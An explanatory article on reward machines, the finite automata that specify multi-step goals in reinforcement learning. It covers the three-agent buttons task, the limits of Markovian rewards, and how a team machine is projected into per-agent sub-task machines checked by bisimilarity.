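# Reward machines for cooperative teams: stating multi-step objectives for several learning agents as finite automata

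## What is a reward machine, and how does it state a goal for a team?

A reward machine is a finite automaton that supplies the reward in a reinforcement learning problem. It reads named events from the environment, such as "yellow button pressed", changes state as they arrive, and outputs a numerical reward with each change. Because its state depends on which events have occurred and in what order, it can specify a goal with several steps, such as pressing the yellow button, then the green one, then having two robots stand on the red one together.

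Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) proposed reward machines for a single learner in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) explain the motive in a longer treatment, *Reward Machines*. In most applications somebody has to program the reward function, yet learning algorithms usually treat it as a black box that returns a number. A learner with access to its structure might learn faster. Earlier researchers had described tasks as sequences of sub-goals, or in linear temporal logic (a formal language for statements about order in time), and then generated a reward from that description. Toro Icarte and co-authors wrote the reward itself as an automaton. Neary, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used one such automaton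 to state the task of a whole team.

### Reinforcement learning with one agent and with several

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent takes an action a in its current state s. The environment then moves to a next state s′, and the agent receives a reward r, a number that scores the step. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

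The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩. S and A are the finite sets of states and actions, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. The agent's objective is a policy that makes the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

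as large as possible. This sum is the discounted reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives twenty steps from now is worth about 0.12 today, and one that arrives forty steps from now about 0.015, so the agent has a reason to hurry.

Many algorithms derive a policy from a q-function. The value q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Q-learning, used in the first experiments with team machines, estimates these values for the best policy. After each step, it moves its estimate of q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

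A cooperative Markov game extends the model to n agents. Each agent i has its own local states Sᵢ and actions Aᵢ. A joint state lists one local state per agent, and a joint action lists one action per agent. All the agents receive the same reward R, which depends on the joint state, the joint action and the next joint state. The numbers of joint states and joint actions grow quickly with n. Three agents on a grid of a hundred cells, with five moves each, have up to a million joint positions and 125 joint actions.

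Neary and co-authors also assume independent dynamics, meaning that one agent's movements do not affect what another agent's actions do. The probability of a joint move is then the product of the agents' separate probabilities pᵢ(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ).

When agents share a reward, it is hard to work out how much each agent's behaviour contributed to it, a difficulty that a lone agent does not have. If three robots receive a single reward of 1 at the end of a long episode, none of them can easily tell which of its own moves helped. *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (Shah, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the credit assignment problem.

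Reward misspecification, a mismatch between the reward as written and the outcome its designer wanted, is a different problem that can arise with one agent or many. Suppose a designer wants a door open and gives the agent a reward of 1 each time it presses the button that opens the door. An agent that maximises this reward may keep pressing the button for the rest of the episode.

The reward r(s, a, s′) in a Markov decision process is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Many ordinary tasks do not fit that form directly. In the task "bring coffee to the office", the agent should receive a reward for entering the office only if it has already visited the coffee machine, but the final step through the door may be the same whether or not it has. A reward that depends on history in this way is non-Markovian. Reward machines express such rewards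 using a finite amount of memory.

### Events, the labelling function and the machine

A reward machine's input consists of events, which are named high-level occurrences that the task refers to, rather than coordinates or camera images. A labelling function, L, is the rule or detector that determines which events occur in a given state of the environment.

Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of a single step. Three agents stand at grid positions (1, 0), (5, 0) and (8, 0). The first moves right and the others stay where they are. If the move succeeds, the first agent is at (2, 0), where the yellow button is, and the labelling function attaches the label "yellow button pressed" to the step. The machine receives only this label, not the coordinates, so an error in detecting events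 would give it an incorrect record of what happened.

In the version that Neary and colleagues use for teams, a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u_I, Σ, δ, σ⟩ with these parts:

- U is a finite, non-empty set of machine states. Each one stands for a stage of the task.
- u_I is the initial machine state.
- Σ is the finite set of events.
- δ is the transition function. Given a machine state u and an event e, it returns the next machine state δ(u, e).
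- σ is the output function. It assigns a number, the reward, to a move from machine state u to machine state u′.

This kind of automaton, which produces an output on each transition, is called a Mealy machine. Both δ and σ are partial functions, so a designer need not define a transition for every event in every machine state. An event with no transition from the current machine state leaves the machine in that state.

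Most work on teams uses a narrow class of reward machine, the task-completion machine. The designer marks a subset F of the machine's states as final. The machine outputs 1 when it moves from a state outside F into F, and 0 on every other transition. No transition leads out of F, so the machine outputs 1 at most once per episode. Without discounting, the expected reward of a policy is the probability that the team completes the task. With discounting, a team that finishes sooner also scores higher, because the same output of 1 is discounted less.

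An agent that learns from a reward machine needs a policy that takes both the environment state s and the machine state u as input, because the right move in a given grid cell can change when the task enters a new stage. Toro Icarte and co-authors note that the reward may be non-Markovian over the environment states S but is Markovian over pairs ⟨s, u⟩. Varricchione and colleagues extend this to teams with a joint policy that maps the joint state and the machine state to probabilities over joint actions.

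### The three-agent buttons task

Neary and co-authors introduce team machines with an example that later authors have reused. The environment is a ten-by-ten grid with fixed walls, three agents, three buttons and one goal location. The team succeeds when agent 1 reaches the goal.

A red region blocks agent 1, a yellow region blocks agent 2 and a green region blocks agent 3. Each agent can cross its region only after the team has pressed the button of the same colour. One agent can press the yellow or green button alone, but the red button works only when two agents occupy it at the same time.

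The layout forces the agents to act in a fixed order. Agent 1 presses the yellow button, which lets agent 2 cross the yellow region and reach the green button. When agent 2 presses it, agent 3 can cross the green region. Agents 2 and 3 then stand together on the red button, which opens the red region, and agent 1 walks to the goal. Agent 1 acts first and last, and in between it depends on two teammates whose positions it cannot observe.

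Each agent can move right, left, up or down, or stay put. In the original experiments, a moving agent has a 2% chance of slipping into an adjacent cell. Varricchione and co-authors restate the task with a 20% chance, so training times from the two papers may not be directly comparable.

The coloured regions do not fit well with the assumption of independent dynamics. Whether agent 2 can enter the yellow region depends on whether agent 1 has pressed a button, and the product formula has no term for that. One could repair the formula by letting each agent's movement probabilities depend on the stage of the task as well as on its own cell. The agents still cannot push, block or carry one another, which is probably the part of the assumption that matters most here.

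The task needs eight events:

- Y, G and R: the team has pressed the yellow, green or red button.
- 2on and 2off: agent 2 has stepped onto the red button, or off it.
- 3on and 3off: the same for agent 3.
- Goal: agent 1 has reached the goal location.

The machine includes the four on and off events because R requires two agents at once. Without them, it could not represent one agent waiting on the button when the other has not arrived.

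The team machine has eight machine states, and u₇ is the only final one.

| Machine state | Stage of the task | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| u_I | No button pressed yet | Y → u₁ |
| u₁ | Yellow region open | G → u₂ |
| u₂ | Green region open, nobody on the red button | 2on → u₃; 3on → u₄ |
| u₃ | Agent 2 alone on the red button | 3on → u₅; 2off → u₂ |
| u₄ | Agent 3 alone on the red button | 2on → u₅; 3off → u₂ |
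| u₅ | Both agents on the red button | R → u₆; 3off → u₃; 2off → u₄ |
| u₆ | Red region open | Goal → u₇ (reward 1) |
| u₇ | Task complete | none |

The states from u₂ to u₅ form a diamond in the machine's graph because Agents 2 and 3 may arrive at the red button in either order. If either agent leaves the button, the machine goes back a stage. The other transitions form a single line because the layout fixes their order.

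In this version, the labelling function L takes the machine state as an input alongside the agents' positions. Neary and colleagues let L output R when agents 2 and 3 are both on the red button and the machine is in u₅. They also allow at most one event per agent per time step. If agent 2 is waiting on the button when agent 3 arrives, that step produces 3on and moves the machine to u₅. L can output R only on a later step, if both agents are still there. If agent 3 steps off at once, L outputs 3off and the machine returns to u₃. The state input therefore makes the two agents hold the button together for a moment before the red region opens.

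Different agents can cause different events in the same time step, and the machine then receives them one at a time in arbitrary order. Under an assumption about how the task is split among the agents, this order does not affect which state the machine ends in.

### Running the machine by hand

Neary and colleagues use the event sequence Y, G, 2on, 3on, R, Goal as their example of success. The machine starts in u_I.

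1. Agent 1 presses the yellow button. Event Y moves the machine to u₁, with reward 0.
2. Agent 2 crosses the yellow region and presses the green button. Event G moves the machine to u₂, with reward 0.
3. Agent 2 steps onto the red button. Event 2on moves the machine to u₃, with reward 0.
4. Agent 3 crosses the green region and joins agent 2. Event 3on moves the machine to u₅, with reward 0.
5. Both agents stay on the button. Event R moves the machine to u₆, with reward 0.
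6. Agent 1 crosses the red region and reaches the goal. The event Goal moves the machine to u₇, which is final, and the reward is 1.

If agent 3 reaches the red button before agent 2, the third and fourth events swap. The machine passes through u₄ on the way to u₅, and the rest of the run is the same.

If the sequence ends after Y, G, 2on, the machine stops in u₃, which is not final, and the total reward is 0. A less obvious case is Y, G, 2on, 2off, 3on. Agent 2 steps on the red button and leaves before agent 3 arrives, so both agents have visited the button, but never at the same time. The machine goes from u_I to u₁, u₂, u₃, back to u₂ and then to u₄, where agent 2 still has to return. The reward is again 0. A designer who recorded only which agents had visited the button would have counted this as a success.

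A total of 0 in this machine means that the team has not finished yet. Some sequence of events leads to u₇ from every other machine state, so no mistake is final. In a draft that Neary and colleagues posted in July 2020, a mistake could be final. The coloured regions were unsafe but did not block anybody. If an agent entered its region before the team had pressed the matching button, the machine moved to an extra state, u₈, with no way out, and the team had failed for the rest of the episode. That machine also needed events for entering each region. In the published task, the environment keeps the agents out, so the machine needs neither those events nor u₈. A designer can therefore express the rule that nobody crosses a region too early through either the physics of the environment or the reward.

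### What changed between one agent and a team

Neary and co-authors changed the original definition in two places, and both changes make machines easier to split among agents.

In the single-agent version, the machine's input at each step is the set of propositions that are true at that moment, and a transition's condition can be a logical formula over them. Toro Icarte and co-authors use the example of an office where a robot fetches coffee and must not step on the decorations. Once the robot has the coffee, the transition that gives a reward of 1 has the condition "at the office and not on a decoration". The team version replaces each set with a single event. Neary and colleagues call this change relatively minor, since a designer can always rename a set of propositions as one event. In the worst case, the renaming could require many events. The office example has eight propositions, which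 form 256 possible sets, though most of these never occur because the robot stands in one place at a time.

The team version also changes the machine's output to a constant for each transition. In the original definition, a machine outputs a reward function, which then scores the environment step in detail. The machine could, for example, penalize the agent for the energy that each movement uses during one stage and ignore energy in the next. Toro Icarte and colleagues called machines that output plain numbers "simple" reward machines and showed that they are a special case of the general kind. Constants don't allow fine-grained scoring within a stage, but this hardly matters for a task-completion machine, which gives no reward before the end.

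In their lecture slides *MARL with Reward Machines*, Alechina and Logan point out that a team's reward machine is formally identical to an individual's, and that its transition function does not specify which agent causes an event. In the buttons task, for example, the event Goal originally meant that agent 1 had reached the goal location, whereas Varricchione and colleagues count it as true when any agent is there. The automaton is the same under both readings, and only the labelling function differs. To give each agent its own machine, a designer therefore has to specify which events that agent can observe or must take into account, because the team machine does not include this information.

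## What can a reward with memory express that a Markovian reward cannot?

A corridor has three cells, with A at the left end, M in the middle and B at the right end. An agent starts in M and can move left or right. Its task is to visit A and then B. The designer wants to give a reward of 1 when the agent enters B after visiting A, and 0 for every other step.

Compare two histories:

- M, A, M, B. The agent has visited A, so its last step should earn 1.
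- M, B. The agent has skipped A, so its last step should earn 0.

In both cases, the agent's last step is to move right from M to B. A Markovian reward r(s, a, s′) assigns a single number to that step, so it cannot give 1 in one case and 0 in the other.

Whatever Markovian reward the designer picks for the corridor, some policy that fails the task scores at least as well as every policy that completes it. This is because a finite Markov decision process with a discount factor below 1 always has an optimal policy that takes a fixed action in each state. In the corridor, such a policy either always moves left from M and never reaches B, or always moves right and never reaches A.

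### Three notions of a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked how far this problem extends. They argue that a designer may care about more than a single best behaviour, and they study three ways to define a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal while every other policy scores lower
- a partial ordering of policies, which can also separate the mediocre from the terrible
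- a partial ordering of trajectories, meaning histories of a fixed length.

For each definition, they prove that some task in some environment has no suitable Markovian reward. One small example, which covers all three definitions, is an environment with two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The agent should use each action in exactly one of the states, so two policies are acceptable: a₁ in s₀ with a₂ in s₁, and the reverse. If a Markovian reward makes both policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the two policies that repeat one action are also optimal. For the same reason, no Markovian reward can produce an ordering that places the acceptable pair above the other pair.

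For trajectories, simple arithmetic gives the result. A history with action a in s₀ and action b in s₁ scores R(s₀, a) + γR(s₁, b). Adding the scores of the two good histories gives

R(s₀, a₁) + R(s₀, a₂) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γR(s₁, a₂),

and adding the scores of the two bad histories gives exactly the same sum. The good histories cannot both beat the bad ones.

A more natural task of this kind is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. It has four acceptable policies, one per direction. Any Markovian reward that makes all four optimal also makes it optimal to go up in one cell and left in the next.

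A reward machine can handle both tasks if its events include the agent's actions. For the grid, it would record the first direction and give a reward of 1 per step until the agent turns. Reward machines also cannot express another counterexample from Abel and colleagues, in which two policies differ only in what they do in a state the agent never enters, and the designer accepts just one of them. The two policies behave identically, so no reward computed from histories can rank one above the other, though few designers would mind.

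### Finding a Markovian reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that take a task and an environment and either return a suitable Markovian reward or establish that none exists. The algorithms rely on the fact that a policy's value is linear in the reward. The value is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's reward times the discounted number of times the policy is expected to use that pair. The requirement that one policy score higher than another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear program finds rewards that maximize ε, the smallest gap in value between policies that the task requires to be ranked this way. If ε cannot exceed 0, the task has no Markovian reward.

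Given a set of acceptable policies, the program needs to compare them only with the "fringe", the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because any worse policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and those improvements must pass through the fringe.

These algorithms run in time polynomial in the size of the task description, but that size can grow exponentially with the number of states, because a full ordering of policies can list as many as |A| to the power |S| of them. The algorithms also need the environment's transition probabilities, which a reinforcement learner usually lacks. A version of the problem becomes NP-hard if the rewards must come from a finite list of values. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

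Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and ran the algorithm on each set. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed by any Markovian reward. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Failures therefore also occur outside contrived cases, though random sets of policies probably resemble few tasks that a person would assign.

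They also tested a designed reward on a four-by-three grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways with probability 0.35. Two policies were acceptable, both very cautious near the fire. With the designed reward, Q-learning soon found one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour on average over 50 runs.

### Averages, risk and what could have happened

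Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, start from kinds of task that people commonly want. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters. They note that a Markovian reward can always meet the weaker standard of making a chosen policy optimal if that policy takes a fixed action in each state. This does not help with the corridor task, because no such policy completes it.

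In multi-objective tasks, the agent receives several rewards and the designer specifies how to trade them off. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markovian reward can express the trade-off only if the trade-off amounts to a weighted sum of the rewards. Except in degenerate cases, a Markovian reward therefore cannot express the goal of giving one reward strict priority over another, maximising the worst of several rewards, or maximising one while keeping another above a threshold.

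A reward machine does not remove this limit, because it computes total reward from one history, while these goals concern averages over many. Suppose a delivery robot serves two floors, and the designer wants to maximise the average number of parcels delivered per day to the worse-served floor. Each morning the robot goes to one floor, stays there and delivers ten parcels. If it always picks the same floor, the worse-served floor averages zero. If it picks by tossing a coin, each floor averages five. But under any reward computed from single histories, the coin-tossing policy's expected reward is halfway between those of always choosing floor 1 and always choosing floor 2, so it cannot beat both.

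A reward machine can express a related goal by counting each day's parcels per floor and giving the smaller count as the reward in the evening. The coin-tosser would then score 0, and a robot that delivers four parcels to each floor would score 4. If the designer wants fairness every day, this may be the better goal.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways to state an objective and found a similar limit. A designer may want some history to occur with probability at least one half and not care how far the probability exceeds that. No function that scores histories one at a time can express this, because a higher score for that history always gives the agent a reason to make it more likely.

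Reward machines have more of an advantage on risk-sensitive tasks. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such a preference by applying a concave function f, which flattens as it rises, to the outcome. Let G₁ and G₂ be the discounted totals under two Markovian rewards. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and both totals rank all conceivable histories the same way, then G₁ = b·G₂ + a for some constants a and b, with b > 0. A second Markovian reward that keeps the same ranking can therefore only rescale or shift the total, so it cannot reproduce the flattening of f.

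Since f applies to the total of one history, a reward machine can hold the running total in its state and give f(total) as the reward at the end. If f is the square root, the sure option is worth 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66, so the agent chooses the sure option. This requires the total to take finitely many values. With discounting, the total also depends on when each reward arrived, so the designer has to round it or limit the episode's length. A reward machine still cannot cap the variance of the score between episodes, because variance is a property of many histories.

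The third class is what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do. Their example is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. An ordinary reward can replace such an instruction in any single known environment. They prove that no single ordinary reward can replace it in every environment, unless the instruction does not really depend on the environment.

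Memory does not help with this. Two buildings could have the same floor plan, except that in one a door locks behind the robot. If the robot walks through and never tries to go back, its history is the same in both buildings, but it has broken the instruction only in the one where the door locks. A designer could add an event for "the way back is closed", but would have to know which doors lock. With that knowledge, the designer could penalise the step just as well with a Markovian reward.

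### Pairing the environment state with the machine state

The corridor task depends on one fact about the past, which a three-state machine can record. In u₀ the agent has not visited A, in u₁ it has, and u₂ is final. Event A moves the machine from u₀ to u₁. Event B moves it from u₁ to u₂ with an output of 1, and has no effect in u₀.

To train an agent on this reward, Toro Icarte and colleagues define a new Markov decision process, called the product, whose states are pairs ⟨s, u⟩ of an environment state and a machine state. If action a takes the environment from s to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), it takes the product from ⟨s, u⟩ to ⟨s′, u′⟩ with the same probability, where u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)) is the machine's state after the events of that step. The reward for the step is the machine's output. Every policy earns the same expected discounted reward in the product as in the original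 environment with the machine running alongside it, so an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning can solve the task.

The corridor has nine pairs, but only five can occur before the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, their values are:

| Pair | Situation | Best move | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨M, u₀⟩ | Start, A not yet visited | left | 0.81 |
| ⟨B, u₀⟩ | In B too early | left | 0.73 |
| ⟨A, u₁⟩ | In A | right | 0.90 |
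| ⟨M, u₁⟩ | Back in the middle, A visited | right | 1 |
| ⟨B, u₂⟩ | Task complete | none | 0 |

Moving right from M, the step that caused the trouble, is now two different steps. From ⟨M, u₀⟩ it leads to ⟨B, u₀⟩ and earns 0, while from ⟨M, u₁⟩ it leads to ⟨B, u₂⟩ and earns 1. The policy can therefore go left from M the first time and right the second.

*Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) extends the product to machines that allow several next states for the same input, so the agent chooses the next machine state together with its action. According to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), for both discounted and long-run average rewards, some optimal strategy depends only on the current environment state and machine state. In the original environment, this strategy has finite memory, which is the machine state.

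### Is this just a Markovian reward with a bigger state?

A reward machine adds no expressive power if the designer is free to extend the state. The reward over pairs is Markovian, and the designer could have put a "visited A" flag into the state from the start. More generally, any reward that depends on history becomes Markovian if the state contains the whole history. Abel and colleagues set such rewards aside, partly because it is unclear whether the state space should also change if the reward may use history. They also doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of histories grows so fast with their length.

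The argument for reward machines is practical. There are about a million sequences of twenty left or right moves, and an agent would rarely see the same one twice. The corridor machine groups these sequences into three classes. In the buttons task, adding the machine's eight states multiplies the number of joint states by at most eight. The designer also has to write down which distinctions matter, in a table that a colleague can check for missing transitions.

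A learning algorithm can also use that table to work out, after each real step, what the same step would have earned in every other machine state. An agent that enters B too early earns 0, but the algorithm can record that this step would have earned 1 from u₁. The agent therefore has some experience of finishing the task before it first visits A. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these records counterfactual experiences and prove that tabular Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy with them, provided it keeps trying every action in every state.

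A programmer could get the same benefits from a hand-made flag by giving the algorithm the rules for when the flag changes and the reward for each change, but those rules would be a reward machine.

### Counting without a limit

A reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues explain that with more states, the reward can also depend on history, but only as far as a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish histories. A regular expression is a pattern built from sequence, choice and repetition. Reward machines can therefore express loops, conditions and interleaved sequences, but not counting without an upper limit.

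No reward machine can give a reward of 1 exactly when the agent has visited A and B equally often, because a machine has only finitely many states. If it has n states, two of the n + 1 counts from 0 to n visits to A, say i and j, must leave it in the same state. If the agent then visits B i times, the machine gives the same reward in both cases, even though the visits balance only in the case that began with i visits to A.

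A reward machine can track the difference between the two counts if that difference is bounded, but a larger bound requires more states. If the difference never exceeds 100 in either direction, a machine with 201 states can track it. Toro Icarte and colleagues say that going beyond regular languages would require an external memory, which they leave to future work.

### Tasks that never end

A team on patrol might have to keep visiting A forever and never enter a hazard, so its task has no final state. Linear temporal logic and omega-automata can both state such conditions on infinite runs. Omega-automata are finite automata that accept or reject an infinite run according to which of their states keep recurring.

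Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, study how to turn these conditions into rewards. In their example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car can stay where it is, drive to the station or drive back, and its score is the average reward per step over an endless run. Under any Markovian reward, a car that visits once and then stays at home forever gets the same score as a car that never leaves home, because a single trip does not change the average over infinitely many steps. A Markovian reward therefore cannot make only the right behaviour optimal.

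A three-state machine can do this by recording whether the car has made no visits, one visit or more than one, and giving a reward of 1 per step while the count is one. Le and colleagues prove that a reward machine with average reward can replace any objective that an omega-automaton can express, without changing which policies are best. However, their machines take the full environment transition as input. They point out that an earlier impossibility result still applies to machines that take only event labels as input, as team machines usually do.

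There is no general translation from temporal logic to discounted reward. Subramani and colleagues trace a related limit to continuity. Under a discounted reward machine, a tiny change in the policy changes the score only slightly, whereas a condition on an infinite run can make the score jump. Suppose a robot must never step on a decoration, and its policy has a 0.001 probability of doing so at each time step. Over an endless run it will almost surely step on one, so its probability of satisfying the condition is 0. If a reward machine gives a penalty of 1 for the first mistake, with γ = 0.9, the expected loss is only about 0.01.

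A temporal logic formula is either true or false of a run, so it cannot rank three outcomes as good, better and best. A reward machine can rank them by giving each a different reward. Subramani and colleagues conclude that each approach can express tasks that the other cannot.

A logical condition also supplies no reward by itself, so someone has to decide when to reward the agent and by how much. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, finds that existing methods with optimality guarantees need a lot of data and leave it unclear how to set key parameters. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) combines numerical rewards with conditions on infinite runs and applies Q-learning to a patrol task with hazards.

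*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) keeps the reward machine but defines its events in signal temporal logic. Formulas in this logic describe measurements over time, for instance that a car has kept a safe distance for the last few seconds. The labelling function therefore takes the history so far as input instead of a single step, which moves part of the memory out of the machine.

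### Noisy rewards

A reward machine outputs a fixed number on each transition, but some rewards vary by chance. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) gives the example of a mining task in which an agent has to pick up equipment, find gold or platinum and carry it to a marketplace without stepping into a trap. An ordinary machine could output 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. But the ore's purity and the market price fluctuate, so the same sequence of events may give a reward of 0.95 in one episode and 1 in the next.

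A stochastic reward machine assigns a probability distribution to each transition and draws the agent's reward from it. Corazza and colleagues restrict the distributions to bounded intervals. If every interval is a single point, the machine is an ordinary reward machine.

Corazza and colleagues prove that two stochastic machines lead to the same optimal policy if their expected outputs agree after every sequence of events. A designer who writes the machine by hand can therefore use the average price as a fixed number, and an agent that maximises expected reward loses nothing. A risk-averse designer could not make this substitution, because the spread of prices would matter too.

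Noise is a bigger problem when an algorithm has to infer the machine from observed rewards. If the same sequence of events yields 0.95 in one episode and 1 in another, no machine with fixed outputs fits both. Even without such a contradiction, the algorithm may add states to fit the noise. Corazza and colleagues assume a known bound on the noise. Their algorithm looks for the smallest machine whose expected outputs lie within that bound of every reward that contradicted an earlier guess, then re-estimates those outputs from the recorded episodes. It converges to an optimal policy as long as the noise cannot hide the difference between two outputs.

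They ran each method ten times on the mining task. Their algorithm reached the best policy sooner than a simpler method that replayed each contradictory episode 20 times to average out the noise. An older algorithm for noise-free rewards kept inferring larger machines until it ran out of time. Without the noise, all three did equally well.

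## How is a team's task split into one machine per agent, and when is the split faithful?

The simplest way to train a team on a reward machine is to treat all the agents as a single learner with a central policy. The policy's size grows exponentially with the number of agents, and Neary and colleagues put it at about two billion stored values for the three-agent buttons task. A central controller would also have to exchange messages with every agent at every time step.

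Each agent could instead have its own policy while all of them learn from the same team machine. The shared reward then doesn't show which agents helped, as Shah and colleagues explain with a grid task called Repairs. Any two of three robots must meet at a headquarters, which sends a signal to two communication stations. After that, robots must visit both stations, in either order. Suppose robots 1 and 2 meet, robot 2 visits both stations, and robot 3 never moves. The machine outputs a reward of 1 to all three robots, which reinforces robot 3's standing still. Conversely, if robot 3 visits one station and robot 2 gets lost on the way to the other, robot 3 receives 0 even though its visit was useful.

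Neary and colleagues therefore derive a smaller machine for each agent, called a sub-task machine, by projection. Each agent's policy then depends only on the agent's own position and the state of its own machine. In the buttons task, the three sub-task machines have four, five and four states. With a hundred cells and five moves, the three agents together store at most 6,500 values.

### Projection, step by step

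The designer first gives each agent i a local event set Σᵢ, containing the events that the agent can observe or must take into account. Every event in the task must belong to at least one of these sets. For the buttons task, Neary and colleagues choose:

- Agent 1: Y, R, Goal
- Agent 2: Y, G, 2on, 2off, R
- Agent 3: G, 3on, 3off, R

Agent 1 needs R in order to detect when the red region opens. It does not need G, because the green button matters to it only as a step towards the red one. Y, G and R are called shared events because each belongs to more than one local event set.

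The next step is to find the team-machine states that agent i cannot tell apart. Neary and colleagues define an equivalence relation, written ~ᵢ, as the smallest one that meets two conditions:

1. If an event outside Σᵢ takes the team machine from u to u′, then u ~ᵢ u′.
2. If u ~ᵢ v, and some event in Σᵢ leads from u to u′ and from v to v′, then u′ ~ᵢ v′.

The first condition merges two states when the agent cannot notice the move between them. The second keeps the smaller machine deterministic by ensuring that each event leads from a merged state to a single successor. A program applies the first condition once and then repeats the second until no more states merge, which takes at most |U| merging steps.

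The merged groups become the states of the sub-task machine, and the group that contains u_I is its initial state. If an event in Σᵢ takes the team machine from a member of one group to a member of another, the same event takes the sub-task machine from the first group to the second. A group is final if at least one of its members is final in the team machine. The sub-task machine outputs 1 when it enters a final group and 0 otherwise.

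For agent 1, the events to ignore are G and the four on and off events. They connect u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄ and u₅, so all five states merge, and the second condition requires no further merging. The diamond in the team machine becomes part of a single state in which agent 1 waits.

For agent 2, the events to ignore are 3on, 3off and Goal. Ignoring 3on merges u₂ with u₄ and u₃ with u₅, so the diamond reduces to two states, one with agent 2 off the red button and one with agent 2 on it. Ignoring Goal merges u₆ with u₇.

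Agent 3's machine ignores the events Y, 2on, 2off and Goal. Ignoring Y merges u_I with u₁, ignoring 2on merges u₂ with u₃ and u₄ with u₅, and ignoring Goal again merges u₆ with u₇.

| Agent | Sub-task machine | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {u_I} –Y→ {u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄, u₅} –R→ {u₆} –Goal→ {u₇} | Press yellow, wait for red, go to the goal |
| 2 | {u_I} –Y→ {u₁} –G→ {u₂, u₄} –2on→ {u₃, u₅} –R→ {u₆, u₇}, with 2off leading back | Wait for yellow, press green, stand on red until it works |
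| 3 | {u_I, u₁} –G→ {u₂, u₃} –3on→ {u₄, u₅} –R→ {u₆, u₇}, with 3off leading back | Wait for green, stand on red until it works |

The final group for agents 2 and 3 contains both u₆ and u₇, because neither agent has Goal in its local event set. Their machines output 1 as soon as the red button works, before agent 1 has reached the goal.

### Putting the parts back together

One can check whether the three small machines still describe the original task by comparing their parallel composition with the team machine. The composition is a machine whose state lists one state from each small machine. When an event occurs, every machine with that event in its event set makes a transition, and the others stay in their current states. If any machine with the event in its set has no transition for it from its current state, the composition has none either. The composition is in a final state when all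 its machines are.

*Fault-tolerant Cooperative Tasking for Multi-agent Systems* (2011) contains a very small example. One machine reads e₁ and then a, and another reads a and then e₂. Suppose robot 1 picks up a parcel (e₁) and hands it to robot 2 (a), and robot 2 puts it on a shelf (e₂). If each machine's states are 0, 1 and 2, the composition starts in (0, 0). The event a cannot happen yet, because it needs both machines and the first is still waiting for e₁. The only possible run is

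(0, 0) –e₁→ (1, 0) –a→ (2, 1) –e₂→ (2, 2).

The composition can reach only four of the nine pairs of states, and these four behave exactly like a four-state team machine that reads e₁, a, e₂.

Bisimilarity makes "behave exactly like" precise. Two machines with the same events are bisimilar if one can pair up their states so that:

- their initial states form a pair
- in every pair, either both states are final or neither is
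- whenever one state of a pair has a transition on some event, the other has a transition on the same event, and the two successors also form a pair.

A single state may appear in several pairs, so bisimilar machines can have different numbers of states. Two deterministic machines are bisimilar exactly when they allow the same event sequences and finish on the same ones.

If a is removed from robot 1's event set, robot 1's machine reads only e₁. The composition can then begin with a, meaning that robot 2 receives a parcel robot 1 has not picked up. The team machine has no transition on a from its initial state, so it is not bisimilar to the composition.

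A set of sub-task machines is a valid decomposition if its parallel composition is bisimilar to the team machine. The three machines for the buttons task meet this condition. At the start only Y can happen, because G requires agents 2 and 3 to move together and agent 2's machine has no transition on G until Y has occurred. After Y and G, the events 2on and 3on can come in either order because each belongs to one agent, which recreates the diamond. R requires a transition in all three machines, and the only reachable combination of states that allows this corresponds to u₅. The composition has 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 states, but only eight are reachable, one for each state of the team machine.

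### Leaving out the yellow button

Neary and colleagues use the yellow button to show how a poor choice of local event sets can make a split fail. If agent 1's set lacks Y, u_I merges with u₁ to u₅, and agent 1's machine requires only that it wait for R and then go to the goal. Agent 1 then has no reason to press the yellow button, so agent 2 never crosses the yellow region and the team never leaves u_I.

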